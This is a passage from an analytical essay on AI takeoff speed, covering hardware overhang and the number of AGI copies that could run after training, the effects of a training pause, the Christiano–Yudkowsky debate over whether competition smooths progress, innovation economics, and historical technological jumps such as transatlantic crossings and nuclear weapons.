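A new training method could bring the opportunity back if its first version used only a tiny fraction of a developer's compute. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024, are a partial example. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the ECI has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But Epoch describes this rise as linear, so the new method seems to have made the trend steeper without causing one large jump.

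## Spare hardware and mass copying

When a developer finishes training a model, it can run the model on the same computers. Training takes so much more computing than running a single copy that the developer of the first AGI could run a huge number of copies almost immediately. This is one kind of hardware overhang, a situation in which far more hardware exists than a new AI system needs to run. The number of AI workers could therefore jump when training ends, even if no developer can leap ahead with a much larger training run.

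### Software that arrives last

The older argument for an overhang, which doesn't involve training, appears in Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). They examined a popular prediction that processing power beyond the human brain's would soon be cheap, and that human-level software would follow within two decades. The software prediction was the weak part. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of their argument, Sandberg wrote that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, without a comparable rise in machine intelligence. Perhaps progress in AI depended on rare insights that had to come one after another, in which case 10,000 researchers working for a year probably couldn't replace 1,000 working for ten.

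How suddenly AI takes off would then depend on whether hardware or software is ready last. If hardware is last, researchers will build AGI as soon as they can afford a computer big enough to run it. The first AGI will fill that computer, and copies will multiply only as fast as the supply of hardware grows. If software is last, hardware will keep improving during the wait. Suppose computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, and the final insight comes 15 years after the hardware was good enough. The same money could then run about a thousand AGIs instead of one. Sandberg concluded that an early takeoff should be fairly gradual and a late one very sharp, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late, smooth one.

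Bostrom took up the idea in "The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion", a chapter of *Superintelligence*. He explained that extra computers could run more copies of an AI, run it faster, or perhaps make it smarter, though he thought the last was less straightforward. He estimated that a project could give a system that runs on one PC thousands of times more computing power for about a million dollars.

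Bostrom also described a "content overhang". An AI that reached human level without having read much could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks and become superintelligent. In *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, one participant asked why an AI that could read so fast wouldn't already have read most of the internet on its way to human level. This has happened with language models, which developers train on much of the internet long before the models reach human level. The participant also expected developers to use up cheap hardware early, and AI Impacts expects much the same.

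### From training to copies

Shulman and Sandberg's argument assumed that if hardware arrived last, little would be left over for copies. That no longer follows, because training and running a model need such different amounts of computing. Running a model takes about two calculations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about six, because the computer must also work out how to adjust each parameter. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data,

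training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

compute to generate one token ≈ 2 × N

Dividing the first by the second gives 3 × D. In the time that training took, the same cluster can therefore generate three times as many tokens as the model trained on. If training took T seconds and each copy produces r tokens a second, the cluster can run

copies = 3 × D ÷ (T × r)

If the cluster trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 100 days, it can then generate 90 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or about 10.4 million a second. That is enough to run roughly a million copies at ten tokens a second each. The number of copies rises with the amount of training data but doesn't depend on the number of parameters, because a model twice as large takes twice as much compute both to train and to run.

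*Counting AGIs*, a survey of such estimates, reports that Davidson estimated about 300,000 copies for GPT-4. He expected the number to rise tenfold with each generation, to 30 million for GPT-6, assuming each generation would train on ten times as much data. Anthropic's Amodei expected millions of copies by about 2027, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

People type at about 1.2 tokens a second and read at about 5.3, so ten tokens a second is a generous estimate for one person. At typing speed, the same cluster could run nine million copies. Copies can also work around the clock, so a million of them would put in as many hours as three million people working eight-hour days. That is only about 2% of the US full-time workforce, but a very large number of people for any single field of research.

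### What lowers the count

The calculation assumes that a token from a model does as much work as a token of human thought. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that a person thinks at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 30,000 tokens an hour. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At those rates, the cluster in the example could do the work of only about 37,000 to 375,000 people at a time.

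Chips are also less efficient at running models than at training them. During training, a chip can process many tokens together. When a model writes an answer, it produces tokens in order, and for each one the chip must again fetch the model's weights from memory, along with stored data about the conversation so far. Serving many users together lets the chip fetch the weights once for all of them, but each user's stored data is separate, and very large groups slow everyone down. A developer therefore has to trade the number of copies against their speed. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5% to 30% of their peak speed when running models. If they reach 40% in training, the count falls by a further factor of 1.3 to 8, and in the worst case the million copies do the work of fewer than 5,000 people.

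Long tasks reduce how much output the same chips can produce, because much of an AI agent's computing goes into reading. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the newest generation of Nvidia chips in use at the end of 2025 could produce with a model like Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open model. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could produce about 20 billion output tokens a second. With 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to how an agent works through a large software project, they could produce only 500 million.

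However, a developer has more chips than it uses for one training run. Epoch AI counted the chips OpenAI used to run models in autumn 2025 and estimated that they could do the work of about seven million people on the tasks GPT-5 could handle, with a 90% confidence interval of 400,000 to around 300 million. Dividing the same computing power by a common estimate of what the human brain uses gives the equivalent of only about 100,000 people. These estimates are too uncertain to support a forecast, but even the lowest is larger than the combined staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI puts at around 10,000.

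### Replacing slightly worse copies

AI Impacts thinks the argument from copying is confused. Almost every product takes much more work to design than to reproduce, and software doesn't need a factory. If easy copying caused jumps, they would happen all the time. They don't, because people usually already have many copies of something slightly worse. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it replaces a player that was nearly as good. AI Impacts concludes that copying can enlarge a jump that has another cause but can't start one. It gives the same reply to the argument that AI systems take far less computing power to run than to train, though it is less sure that it has understood the strongest version of that argument.

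Suppose a developer's chips run a million copies of a model, each doing work worth $10 an hour. A new model of the same size does work worth $11. Switching to it raises the total from $10 million to $11 million an hour, the same 10% gain as with a single copy. But if the old model's work had been worth nothing, the switch would have raised the total from zero to $11 million an hour.

By 2025 such predecessors already occupied the chips. Epoch AI's median estimate was that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, about 20 times what the cluster in the example could generate. An AGI that arrived now would take over chips from models that already write software and answer questions for over a billion people. AI Impacts' reply seems right for these kinds of work.

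This argument is weaker for jobs that earlier models couldn't do at all. AI Impacts accepts that if someone had written human-level software when its analysis appeared, the software would have spread very fast, because computers were doing nothing comparable. But it adds that such software would already have been a jump by other measures. It also doubts that an important new ability could appear from nowhere, since the ability would improve something broader that people had long been working on, such as turning resources into profit.

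AI Impacts is right about where the jump comes from, but that defence understates the importance of copying, which would produce most of the jump's effect. One copy of the first AI that can run a company would hardly affect total profits, but a million copies might transform them. The original jump could be narrow, perhaps the result of adding a missing component, and copying would then spread its effects through the whole economy within weeks.

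Copying can also matter a lot when the earlier model was only slightly worse, if people have to check its work. A developer might have chips for ten million copies and 100,000 people to supervise them. If each person can supervise ten copies, only a million can do useful work. A new model that makes a tenth as many mistakes might let each person supervise a hundred, so all ten million could work. Total output would rise tenfold, although performance on single tasks might improve only slightly. But the number of useful copies grows in step with reliability, so if developers took a year to cut mistakes that far, the workforce would grow over that year, which is fast but not sudden.

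The reply fails most clearly for a new kind of AI that is far more efficient than language models. Byrnes expects the brain-like AI he envisions to need no more than a consumer graphics card. At the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100 chips. If that was 10% to 15% of the world's total, as Epoch AI has estimated, an AGI that needed one H100 could have had over ten million copies on existing chips. Those copies would replace language models, but they might be so much better that the comparison with audio players no longer holds.

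### When the chips are already busy

Little AI hardware stands idle in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models of a fixed size is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand for tokens is growing roughly tenfold. If these trends continue, it expects a shortage soon, especially for long tasks, with higher prices for the best models and more people using smaller ones. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom similarly predicted that as digital minds take up more of the world's computers, investors will bid up the price of computing until running one more copy costs about as much as the copy earns.

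So the overhang that matters today is busy chips that could do more valuable work. A developer can switch the chips that serve its customers to a new model in days. Getting other companies' chips takes longer, because the developer has to outbid their current users. If an AGI's work were worth far more than what those chips already do, the developer would win the bidding, and a chip shortage would make the switch more expensive without preventing it. But the world would gain less than if the chips had been idle, because their old work would stop.

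Heavy computing use per request reduces the number of copies more directly. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report, points out that if models need more computing for each request, a developer can serve fewer copies of each new model at once, and the first human-level AI will cost more to run. Suppose the first AGI reaches human level only by using 1,000 times as many tokens as a person would, which is within the range that *Counting AGIs* considers. The million copies in the example would become a thousand. At 3.4-fold growth a year, hardware alone would take more than five and a half years to restore the million. Better software would shorten that, perhaps by a lot, but the AI population would visibly grow instead of appearing all at once.

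More copies also can't substitute for faster ones. Shulman and Sandberg explained the delay in software by arguing that some research has to happen in sequence. This limits the copies too, because even a million of them can't run an experiment whose design depends on results that aren't in yet. Faster copies could shorten the thinking between experiments, but many experiments would take as long as before.

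### Copies that pool what they learn

So far the copies have been only as able as the model they came from. Dwarkesh Patel, whose doubts about continual learning were discussed earlier, thinks solving it would change this. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he imagines AIs that work throughout the economy, learn on the job as people do, and combine what each copy learns, so that one AI is in effect learning every job in the world. He thinks this AI might become superintelligent quite quickly without any new algorithms.

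A million copies that work for one day collect about 2,700 years of experience between them. People can't gain experience this way, because one surgeon can't pass a skill to another by copying part of a brain. The AI would be getting better at ordinary work and wouldn't need to do any AI research, so this wouldn't be recursive self-improvement in the usual sense.

Combining the lessons is an unsolved technical problem. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, relays AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents could do their jobs, then send what they have learned back to a central model, which would train on it in batches. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a great deal, but the millionth would rarely learn anything the others had not. He guesses that the gains would follow a power law in the number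 of copies. For example, if mistakes fell in proportion to the number of copies raised to the power −0.1, going from a thousand copies to a million would only halve them.

A reader replied on Dwarkesh Podcast that many jobs contain a very long tail of rare situations, and that even the billionth copy of an AI researcher would still notice important things. This reply and the view that each extra copy adds less could both be right, about different kinds of work. A million copies spread over a thousand occupations would give each occupation its first thousand copies, which add the most. Pooling what the copies learn might therefore produce an AI that is good at everything much sooner than one that is far better than the best person at any one thing.

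The amount of computing AI needs to learn could slow the process down. In a reply to Patel's first essay, Greenblatt compared the perhaps 3 × 10^23 calculations a human brain does in a lifetime with training runs that would soon reach 10^27, or over 3,000 lifetimes. If AI could learn as much from each experience as the best people do, with the same amount of computing, existing computers would be enough to make it vastly superhuman almost at once. He thought AI would either learn less from each experience or need more computing to learn as much.

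Separate learning could also reduce the number of copies that the hardware can run. The estimate of a million copies assumes that they share the same weights, so that a chip can fetch them once for many users. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a server has to run more than 2,400 streams of text at once on a given set of weights to be efficient. Someone who used a personal set alone might need over 100 times as much computing for the same output. At that ratio, hardware that could run a million identical copies could run fewer than 10,000 that had each learned their own weights. Developers could avoid most of the extra computing by storing what each copy learns in a small add-on to shared weights, if an add-on can hold enough.

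Patel himself doesn't expect a sudden event. He thinks companies will release early, flawed versions, and in December 2025 he expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years. The AIs would also have to wait for real-world results to learn some things, which AlphaGo Zero never had to do.

### Would a pause build up an overhang?

A ban on training more capable AI could create an overhang. Chips would continue to improve and accumulate, and when the ban ended, developers could use them all at once. If the world's AI computing capacity grew 3.4-fold a year through a two-year ban, the first new training run could be almost 12 times as large as the last one before it. That equals about a year and a half of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. The increase would not count as a jump by AI Impacts' measure, but people would still have to adapt to it suddenly.

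In *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, December 2023), Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for precedents. He looked for cases in which something external, such as a war or a law, had stopped a technology while an important input kept improving, and progress had then caught up quickly.

He found only one case that came close. The land speed record stopped rising in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other uses, and didn't rise much until 1963. In the meantime, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once record-breakers could put them in cars, the record rose extremely fast for two years, though not quite to the old trend, and then stalled again. Few people were spending money on land speed records, so if the technology had been more valuable, developers might have adopted the jet engine sooner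 and more gradually.

Optical cables also went through a pause and then a rapid recovery, but the cause was that the next generation needed three technical changes at once, which is closer to a missing component than to a ban. Prohibition, which banned alcohol in the United States from 1920 to 1933, was a true external pause, but Heninger couldn't find good data on costs. People drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

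Heninger offers several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. After scientists suspended research on recombinant DNA in 1974, they replaced the ban with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. A ban also drives away investors and skilled people, who may not return. If AI developers can't train new models, they may buy fewer chips, so the chips improve more slowly. Heninger concludes that after a pause, AI would be more likely to progress at a similar or slower rate than to catch up.

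This is useful evidence against assuming that a pause must end in a jump, but it isn't strong evidence that a pause can't. Very few technologies have gone through the right kind of pause, so we can't infer much from the lack of good examples. AI also depends unusually directly on its main input. A developer with more chips can often train a larger version of a model it already knows how to build, whereas car builders had to design a new sort of car around the jet engine.

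Heninger's point about demand has also become weaker since 2023, at least for a ban that covers only training. Developers need chips to serve their customers too, and demand for tokens was still growing faster than supply in 2026. So they would have good reason to keep buying chips during such a ban, and could use them for training when it ended. If the ban also limited chip production, developers would have far fewer chips to move to training.

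A pause that began after AI reached human level would have a different effect. *Counting AGIs* calls this an "AI coldsnap" and suggests that governments alarmed by human-level AI might impose one, or that a war over Taiwan might cause one by cutting off the supply of chips. AI would stop getting smarter, and its effect on the economy would depend mainly on how many copies the existing hardware could run. A hundred million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, would have an effect similar to doubling the US workforce, while a few thousand would change very little.

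## Whether competition spreads gains out before they arrive

Several objections to a sudden jump depend on the assumption that something slightly worse than AGI will already be in wide use when AGI arrives. The main reason to expect this is competition. If even a modest improvement in AI is worth a lot of money, somebody should build and sell it before anybody achieves a much larger one.

### Christiano's argument

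Christiano made the best-known case for this in February 2018. His argument has three premises:

1. It is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself.
2. A slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would be nearly as valuable. It would bring almost as much economic growth and almost as much military power.
3. Many well-funded groups want to build valuable AI, so one of them will build the worse version as soon as it can.

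If all three are true, weaker AI transforms the world before extremely powerful AI exists. The same reasoning applies to the weaker AI, which should have had a slightly weaker predecessor, and so on back to today's AI.

Christiano also argued that if a developer can raise a certain sum to train an AGI that could take over the world, somebody could almost certainly have raised half as much six months earlier to train a less capable one that would still transform the world, and earned enormous profits in the meantime.

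Christiano relied on history as well as common sense. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates the historical argument with a graph of British output, which follows a smooth exponential curve through the Industrial Revolution. Yudkowsky thought such graphs show very little, because national output is the sum of so many things that it stays smooth even when some of them jump.

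### The hundredfold gun

AI's value might jump even if its technical performance improves smoothly. For example, a slightly better boat could be the first that can reach the next island. AI Impacts replies that competition should make value rise more smoothly than technical performance.

Suppose guns can shoot bullets at 100 metres a second. Extra speed helps only a little until just above 500 metres a second, where a gun becomes a hundred times more useful. A manufacturer could charge a hundred times as much for such a gun, so manufacturers will spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to produce one. When the gun appears, it is much better but also much more expensive, so value for money hardly changes even if speed jumps.

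Value for money then improves as the gun gets cheaper. If production costs fall by 20% a year, they take about 21 years to fall a hundredfold, so buyers get the whole gain, but spread over two decades.

Competition spreads gains out only if money can buy an early, expensive version. If the faster gun depends on a discovery that nobody can hurry, it might arrive when it costs no more to make than an ordinary gun, and value for money would rise a hundredfold at once. In AI, money can bring forward larger training runs, but it may not bring forward a missing insight.

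Software raises another difficulty, because nearly all of its cost is in development. Competing firms might spend as much on research as they expect to earn, leaving investors with no unusual profit, but users could still get a far better program from one day to the next. AI Impacts describes its argument as theoretical and doesn't know how much evidence supports it.

Human ability might be a threshold of this kind for AI. A small improvement that makes a system competitive with people could raise its value from little to a great deal. AI Impacts doubts this, because people differ widely in skill and a machine's advantage over them varies from task to task. An improving AI would therefore overtake different people at different tasks over a long period.

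### Firms and nations

Robin Hanson expects smooth progress even if nobody foresees what is coming. A nation progresses steadily because it pools the work of a great many firms, although a single firm often progresses in lumps because its fortunes depend on a few products.

Suppose each firm has a 10% chance of doubling its output in any year and otherwise doesn't grow. Firms grow 10% a year on average, but each one grows by either 0% or 100% in a given year. A nation of 1,000 such firms, with equal sizes and independent chances of doubling, also grows 10% a year on average, but its growth in a given year typically differs from that by only about one percentage point.

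Hanson's contrast applies to AI only if many firms contribute and share what they make. A handful of developers account for most of the progress in leading models. If one of them produced half the industry's output and then doubled its own, the total would grow by 50%. In a fast takeoff, a single advance by one developer would be larger than everyone else's progress combined. The steady growth of nations doesn't rule this out, because no firm has ever had a product that could do most kinds of work.

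### Are weaker versions nearly as valuable?

In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky argued that a "slightly worse" system may not be "nearly as valuable", because a system that lacks one component may do almost nothing. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 aeroplane, but those weren't aeroplanes that flew at a fifth of its speed. Yudkowsky also knew of no digital currency that, a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

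His clearest example was the nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, then after n generations

neutrons = starting number × kⁿ

In a pile of uranium with k = 0.999, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 after 10,000 generations. In an almost identical pile with k = 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion.

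Christiano agreed that such systems exist but didn't think AI was one of them. He expected coding assistants to start out poor and become somewhat more useful with each generation. When they debated this, OpenAI had just released Codex, an early model for writing code, and they couldn't agree on whether it was useful at all. So far, programming has gone much as Christiano expected. Developers have found paying customers at every stage, from tools that complete a line of code to agents that work alone for hours.

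Yudkowsky gives the example of a car that can handle 99% of situations on the road. It has almost no economic value, although it would work perfectly well in a new city built for it. In his view, AI will have little effect on the economy until it is clever enough to get around obstacles such as regulation.

Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the debate, replied that large gains could come from work that customers never see, such as designing chips, writing software and organising shipping. Regulators do little to restrict such work. Language models have spread in much this way, through office work and programming. But the objection still applies to medicine, construction and other heavily regulated fields, where a large gap could open between what AI can do and what it is allowed to do.

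### Do investors notice in time?

Christiano's premise about competition is that making something valuable usually takes a lot of work, and that larger rewards lead more people to do that work. He said he would be surprised if a research project produced something worth vastly more than it had cost, though a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him if the project was picked because it had succeeded.

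Yudkowsky answered that investors often miss good ideas until somebody proves them. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's term "secret" for something true and important that hardly anyone knows yet. The Wright brothers spent a tiny part of what the world was spending on transport, and their aeroplane was no less of a surprise because of the rest of that spending. Similarly, the world could spend trillions on AI while a small group worked on the method that leads to AGI. Even financial markets, which have far more participants than AI research, reacted late to Covid-19.

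A research result that autumn showed how hard it is to settle this with examples. EfficientZero, a program that learns Atari video games, reached good scores after only 100,000 frames of play. By one estimate, its predecessor would have needed about four times as many. Yudkowsky first thought this flatly contradicted Christiano's view, because the gain came at the centre of AI research. Christiano replied that few people had worked on learning these games from so little play, and that by his rough guess, results on the benchmark had already improved fourfold in one year and twofold in the next. He thought anything close to world-changing AI would attract over a thousand times as much effort. He would be seriously troubled by a big commercial application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field.

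Spending has since moved closer to what Christiano described. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that if single AGI projects began to cost more than $50 billion, that would be slight evidence for Christiano's view. OpenAI planned to spend about that much on compute in 2026. That figure covers all of its models and customers, so it doesn't quite meet Yudkowsky's test, but it shows that investors no longer ignore AI. They could still be ignoring the right kind of AI, as Byrnes believes.

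Rivals can also respond too slowly. In the same debate, Christiano estimated that Nvidia sold its AI chips at ten times what they cost to make, and he expected competitors to reduce that margin over the following years. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, rose from about 62% in its 2021 financial year to about 75% in 2025. Google and other competitors made AI chips, but demand grew faster. Nvidia's very high profits attracted a lot of investment and still lasted for years, longer than a fast takeoff would take.

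### Rough beginnings

Progress in a technology tends to be less even early on, when few people work on it, nobody has tried the obvious improvements, and one good idea can multiply performance. Christiano accepts this but thinks such jumps rarely matter much, because early versions are so poor. On the day they first flew their aeroplane, none of the Wright brothers' flights lasted a full minute. Aircraft changed travel only after decades of investment, and by then progress was much more regular.

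In Cotra's summary, Christiano thinks AI has already had its Wright brothers moment, perhaps with AlexNet in 2012. If so, the jumps are mostly over, and remaining progress will come from a large industry making many improvements. The leap in Go would fit this pattern because it came when a well-funded laboratory entered a neglected field.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that no general law makes first versions weak. How much a prototype can do depends on the physics of that technology. For example, the first nuclear weapon used in war destroyed a city. He would estimate the effect of the first AI that can do science as well as people by considering what human scientists can do, and would pay little attention to early steam engines.

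Christiano and Yudkowsky therefore agree more about technology in general than it first appears, but they disagree about when in a technology's development AGI will arrive. If AGI is a late product of the methods behind language models, it should arrive in an industry that has already found most of the easy gains. If it is an early product of some other method, it could arrive while progress is still uneven, and the smooth progress of language models would be weak evidence about how it will arrive.

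### When smoothing should fail

The debate suggests several conditions under which competition would do little to spread out a gain:

- Money can't buy an expensive early version, because the obstacle is a discovery.
- Weaker versions are nearly worthless, or the law keeps them off the market.
- Few people with money recognise the right approach.
- One company or government can outspend all the others.
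- Most of the reward goes to whoever is ahead, so that steady improvement pays less than a gamble.

Language model developers mostly don't have to wait for discoveries, because they can pay for larger training runs. Customers buy even weak models, and investors are eager. Brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes describes might depend on a discovery, have worthless early versions and go unnoticed by investors until shortly before it worked. Whether a few developers can outspend everyone else, and whether the leader takes most of the reward, depends more on the market than on the technology.

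### The economics of large bets

Some economic research on how market structure affects innovation bears on whether competing firms prefer small steps or large ones. Economists call an innovation drastic if it lets the innovator charge its full monopoly price, as though its rivals didn't exist, and non-drastic otherwise.

Suppose buyers' demand for a product follows

P = 100 − Q

where P is the price and Q is the quantity they buy at that price. Every firm can make the product at a cost of 60 per unit, so competition keeps the price at 60 and nobody makes a profit. One firm then finds a way to make it at a lower cost, c. A firm with no rivals would earn the most by charging

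monopoly price = (100 + c) ÷ 2

If the innovator's monopoly price is below 60, the rivals can't match it without losing money, so the innovation is drastic. This happens when the innovator's unit cost, c, is below 20. If c is above 20, the rivals keep the innovator from charging its monopoly price, so its best choice is just below 60.

The table shows the innovator's profit at several new costs, treating a price just below 60 as 60. The last column covers a different market, where one firm already had a monopoly at a cost of 60. That firm would have charged 80, sold 20 units and made a profit of 400, so it gains only its new profit minus 400.

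| New cost | Innovator's price | Units sold | Profit for a firm that had none before | Extra profit for an existing monopolist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60 | 40 | 400 | 225 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 800 | 500 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 55 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,625 |

For the firm that had no profit before, the reward is almost exactly proportional to the saving. Cutting the cost by 20 earns twice as much as cutting it by 10, and cutting it by 50 earns about five times as much. Such a firm has no special reason to wait for a drastic innovation when it could earn money from a smaller one first, which supports Christiano's view.

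The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that an existing monopolist gains less from a new method than a competitive firm does, because part of its profit from the method only replaces profit it was already making. Economists call this the replacement effect. In the table, the effect is strongest for small innovations. The monopolist gains 56% as much as a competitive firm from cutting the cost to 50, but 80% as much from cutting it to 10. If the research for each innovation cost 70% of what a competitive firm would earn from it, a competitive firm would pay for all four, while the monopolist would pay only for the two largest. So a secure monopoly could make progress slower and cause it to come in larger steps.

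A monopolist threatened by a newcomer can have more to gain from innovating than the newcomer does. Suppose it expects the newcomer to reach a cost of 40 unless it gets there first. If the monopolist wins, it makes a profit of 900. If it loses, the newcomer charges just under 60 and makes 800, while the monopolist makes nothing. The leading AI developers all have rivals close behind them, so their position is more like this monopolist's, and the replacement effect probably does little to hold them back.

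More competition doesn't always mean more innovation. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied British firms from 1973 to 1994, measuring innovation by patents and competition by profit margins. They found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U. In their explanation, firms that are level with each other innovate to escape competition, and they try harder as it gets fiercer. But a firm that has fallen behind must catch up before it can earn much, and fierce competition reduces what it would earn even then, so it may give up.

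The inverted U describes how often firms innovate. It doesn't show whether competition breaks large steps into small ones, because every innovation in Aghion and colleagues' model is a step of the same size. They also found that the average technological gap between leaders and followers was larger in more competitive industries. This result is more relevant to takeoff, because it means strong competition doesn't guarantee that rivals will stay close together.

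Luís Cabral's *R&D Competition When Firms Choose Variance* (2003) models a long race in which two firms repeatedly choose between a safe and a risky way of making progress. Under some conditions in the model, the leader chooses the safe way and the firm behind chooses the risky one.

For example, a follower might be three steps behind the leader. A safe project moves either firm forward one step. A risky one has a 10% chance of moving it ten steps and otherwise moves it nowhere, so it also averages one step. If the leader chooses the safe project, a follower that does the same stays three steps behind, while one that gambles has a 10% chance of ending up six steps ahead. The follower should therefore gamble if the firm in front earns nearly everything, but gambling has no advantage over the safe project if each extra step adds the same income.

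Competition could then cause jumps. If ten followers make independent gambles of this kind, the chance that at least one leaps past the leader is about 65%. Many competitors may make progress smoother if every improvement finds customers, because they then have good reason to take small steps and sell the results. But if only the best system earns much, those who are behind have good reason to try something radically different.

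The AI market rewards steady progress because weaker models earn money if they are cheap enough, but developers also expect an enormous prize for reaching AGI first. Adding more firms doesn't make a surprise advance more likely if they all copy the leader's method, because they will succeed or fail together.

### What past technologies show

The most systematic historical test comes from AI Impacts (2019), which searched for technologies that had jumped at least ten years ahead of their earlier trend. The search began with about ninety suggestions, many from personal communications or from answers to questions on Facebook and Quora. The researchers then looked for data on the promising ones and measured the jumps.

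AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* covers 38 trends in 21 case studies. It reports 88 jumps worth at least ten years of progress, 39 of which were worth at least a hundred years. Twenty of the trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred years or more.

Those totals make jumps look more common than they are. Some of the 88 were not clear breaks with an established trend, and some events appear in more than one trend. Columbus's second voyage in 1493, for example, counts as a 1,465-year jump in the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic and again in the speed of delivering a military payload. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) also counts each event once, leaving out the doubtful cases. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress at once, and another five brought between ten and a hundred years.

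The choice of cases matters even more. People had suggested these technologies because they seemed to have jumped, so the share that did jump is an upper limit for technology in general. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate count, in which 12 of 50 technologies had a "big" discontinuity. It also cites AI Impacts, which found at least one large and clear jump in 32% of the trends it studied. If only a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, the share falls to 4 of 50, or 8%.

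Both percentages cover the whole history of a technology. If 8% of technologies make such a jump at some point in a century, the chance that a given technology makes one in any particular decade is below 1%. That is a reasonable starting point for somebody who knows nothing about AI, but AI isn't a typical technology, and the decade in which AGI arrived wouldn't be typical either.

Many of the jumps came on measures that people were not paying to improve, which matters for Christiano's argument. AI Impacts considered only one of the jumps it had documented by 2018, nuclear weapons, to be arguably very important. The others involved high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster aeroplanes.

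Penicillin is a useful comparison because it was a famous breakthrough on a problem people cared about a great deal. AI Impacts found that neither penicillin nor anything else between 1916 and 2015 produced a sudden drop in US syphilis deaths worth more than ten years of progress. Doctors had less effective treatments before penicillin, as Christiano's argument would predict. But syphilis usually kills many years after infection, so deaths would have fallen gradually even if a perfect cure had arrived suddenly.

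Atlantic crossings are harder to reconcile with the argument. Merchants and governments had wanted faster crossings for centuries, yet several of the largest jumps occurred there. The figures for messages are from AI Impacts, and those for military payloads are from AI Impacts (2015), last updated in 2021.

| Year | Development | What crossed the ocean faster | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
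| 1858 | First telegraph cable | Short messages | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second telegraph cable | Short messages | 1,335 |
| 1919 | First non-stop flight, in a wartime bomber | Military payloads | 351 |
| 1957 | R-7, the first intercontinental missile | Military payloads | About 500 |

Slightly worse versions of all these technologies did exist. A telegraph cable had linked England and France since 1851, aeroplanes had been making longer and longer flights since 1903, and German V-2 rockets had a range of about 200 miles in 1944. Engineers improved each over years, and customers or governments paid for the earlier versions. But a cable that reaches only nine-tenths of the way across an ocean can't carry messages to the other side, so gradual progress in range led to a sudden drop in crossing time.

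Christiano's argument therefore holds for the overall progress of cables, aircraft and rockets, but not for the specific job of crossing an ocean. For AI, a job like running a company without human help might similarly become possible all at once, even if the abilities it requires improve steadily and sell well along the way. People who tracked those abilities would see it coming, just as people who tracked the range of rockets could have foreseen an ocean crossing.

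The jumps also look smaller in practical use than in the table. The 1858 cable was extremely slow and failed within weeks. Regular transatlantic passenger service by aeroplane began only in 1939, 20 years after the 1919 flight. Ships had become faster so gradually that any new way to cross would have equalled centuries of improvement at their earlier rate.

Yudkowsky doubted that any of this history bears on AI. He argued that whether a much better learning algorithm exists is a fact about computing, which doesn't depend on how quickly bridges got longer. The researcher Carl Shulman answered that we can still learn something from the record about how people discover things. Across a huge range of technologies, including computer science, the work of many contributors usually adds up to fairly regular progress. He added that an enormous leap in algorithms just as AI begins to speed up its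 own development would be a second unlikely event on top of the first.

Shulman's point seems like a good reason to start with a low estimate. It becomes weaker as specific evidence about AI accumulates, and researchers now have far more such evidence than in 2021.

### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the strongest historical case for a jump that mattered. Christiano called them the outer limit of what seemed plausible to him for AI. The bomb that destroyed Hiroshima weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as 15,000 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3,400 times the energy of its own weight in TNT. The best chemical explosives of the time were less than twice as powerful as TNT.

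Governments had paid for better explosives for centuries, but their money didn't make the jump to nuclear bombs more gradual because nobody knew what to spend it on. Physicists first recognized that they had split uranium atoms at the end of 1938, and the first nuclear bombs exploded in 1945. A weaker version wasn't available either, because a bomb with too little uranium or plutonium to sustain a growing chain reaction produces almost no nuclear explosion.

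For its cost, though, the atomic bomb was not obviously more destructive than older weapons. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, cost about $2 billion at the time, enough to buy about 3,000 B-29 bombers at roughly $640,000 each. By the end of the war, the project had exploded three bombs, including a test. In March 1945, B-29s with ordinary incendiary bombs had killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night, a toll comparable to Hiroshima's. AI Impacts therefore counts the atomic bomb as some support for the gun example.

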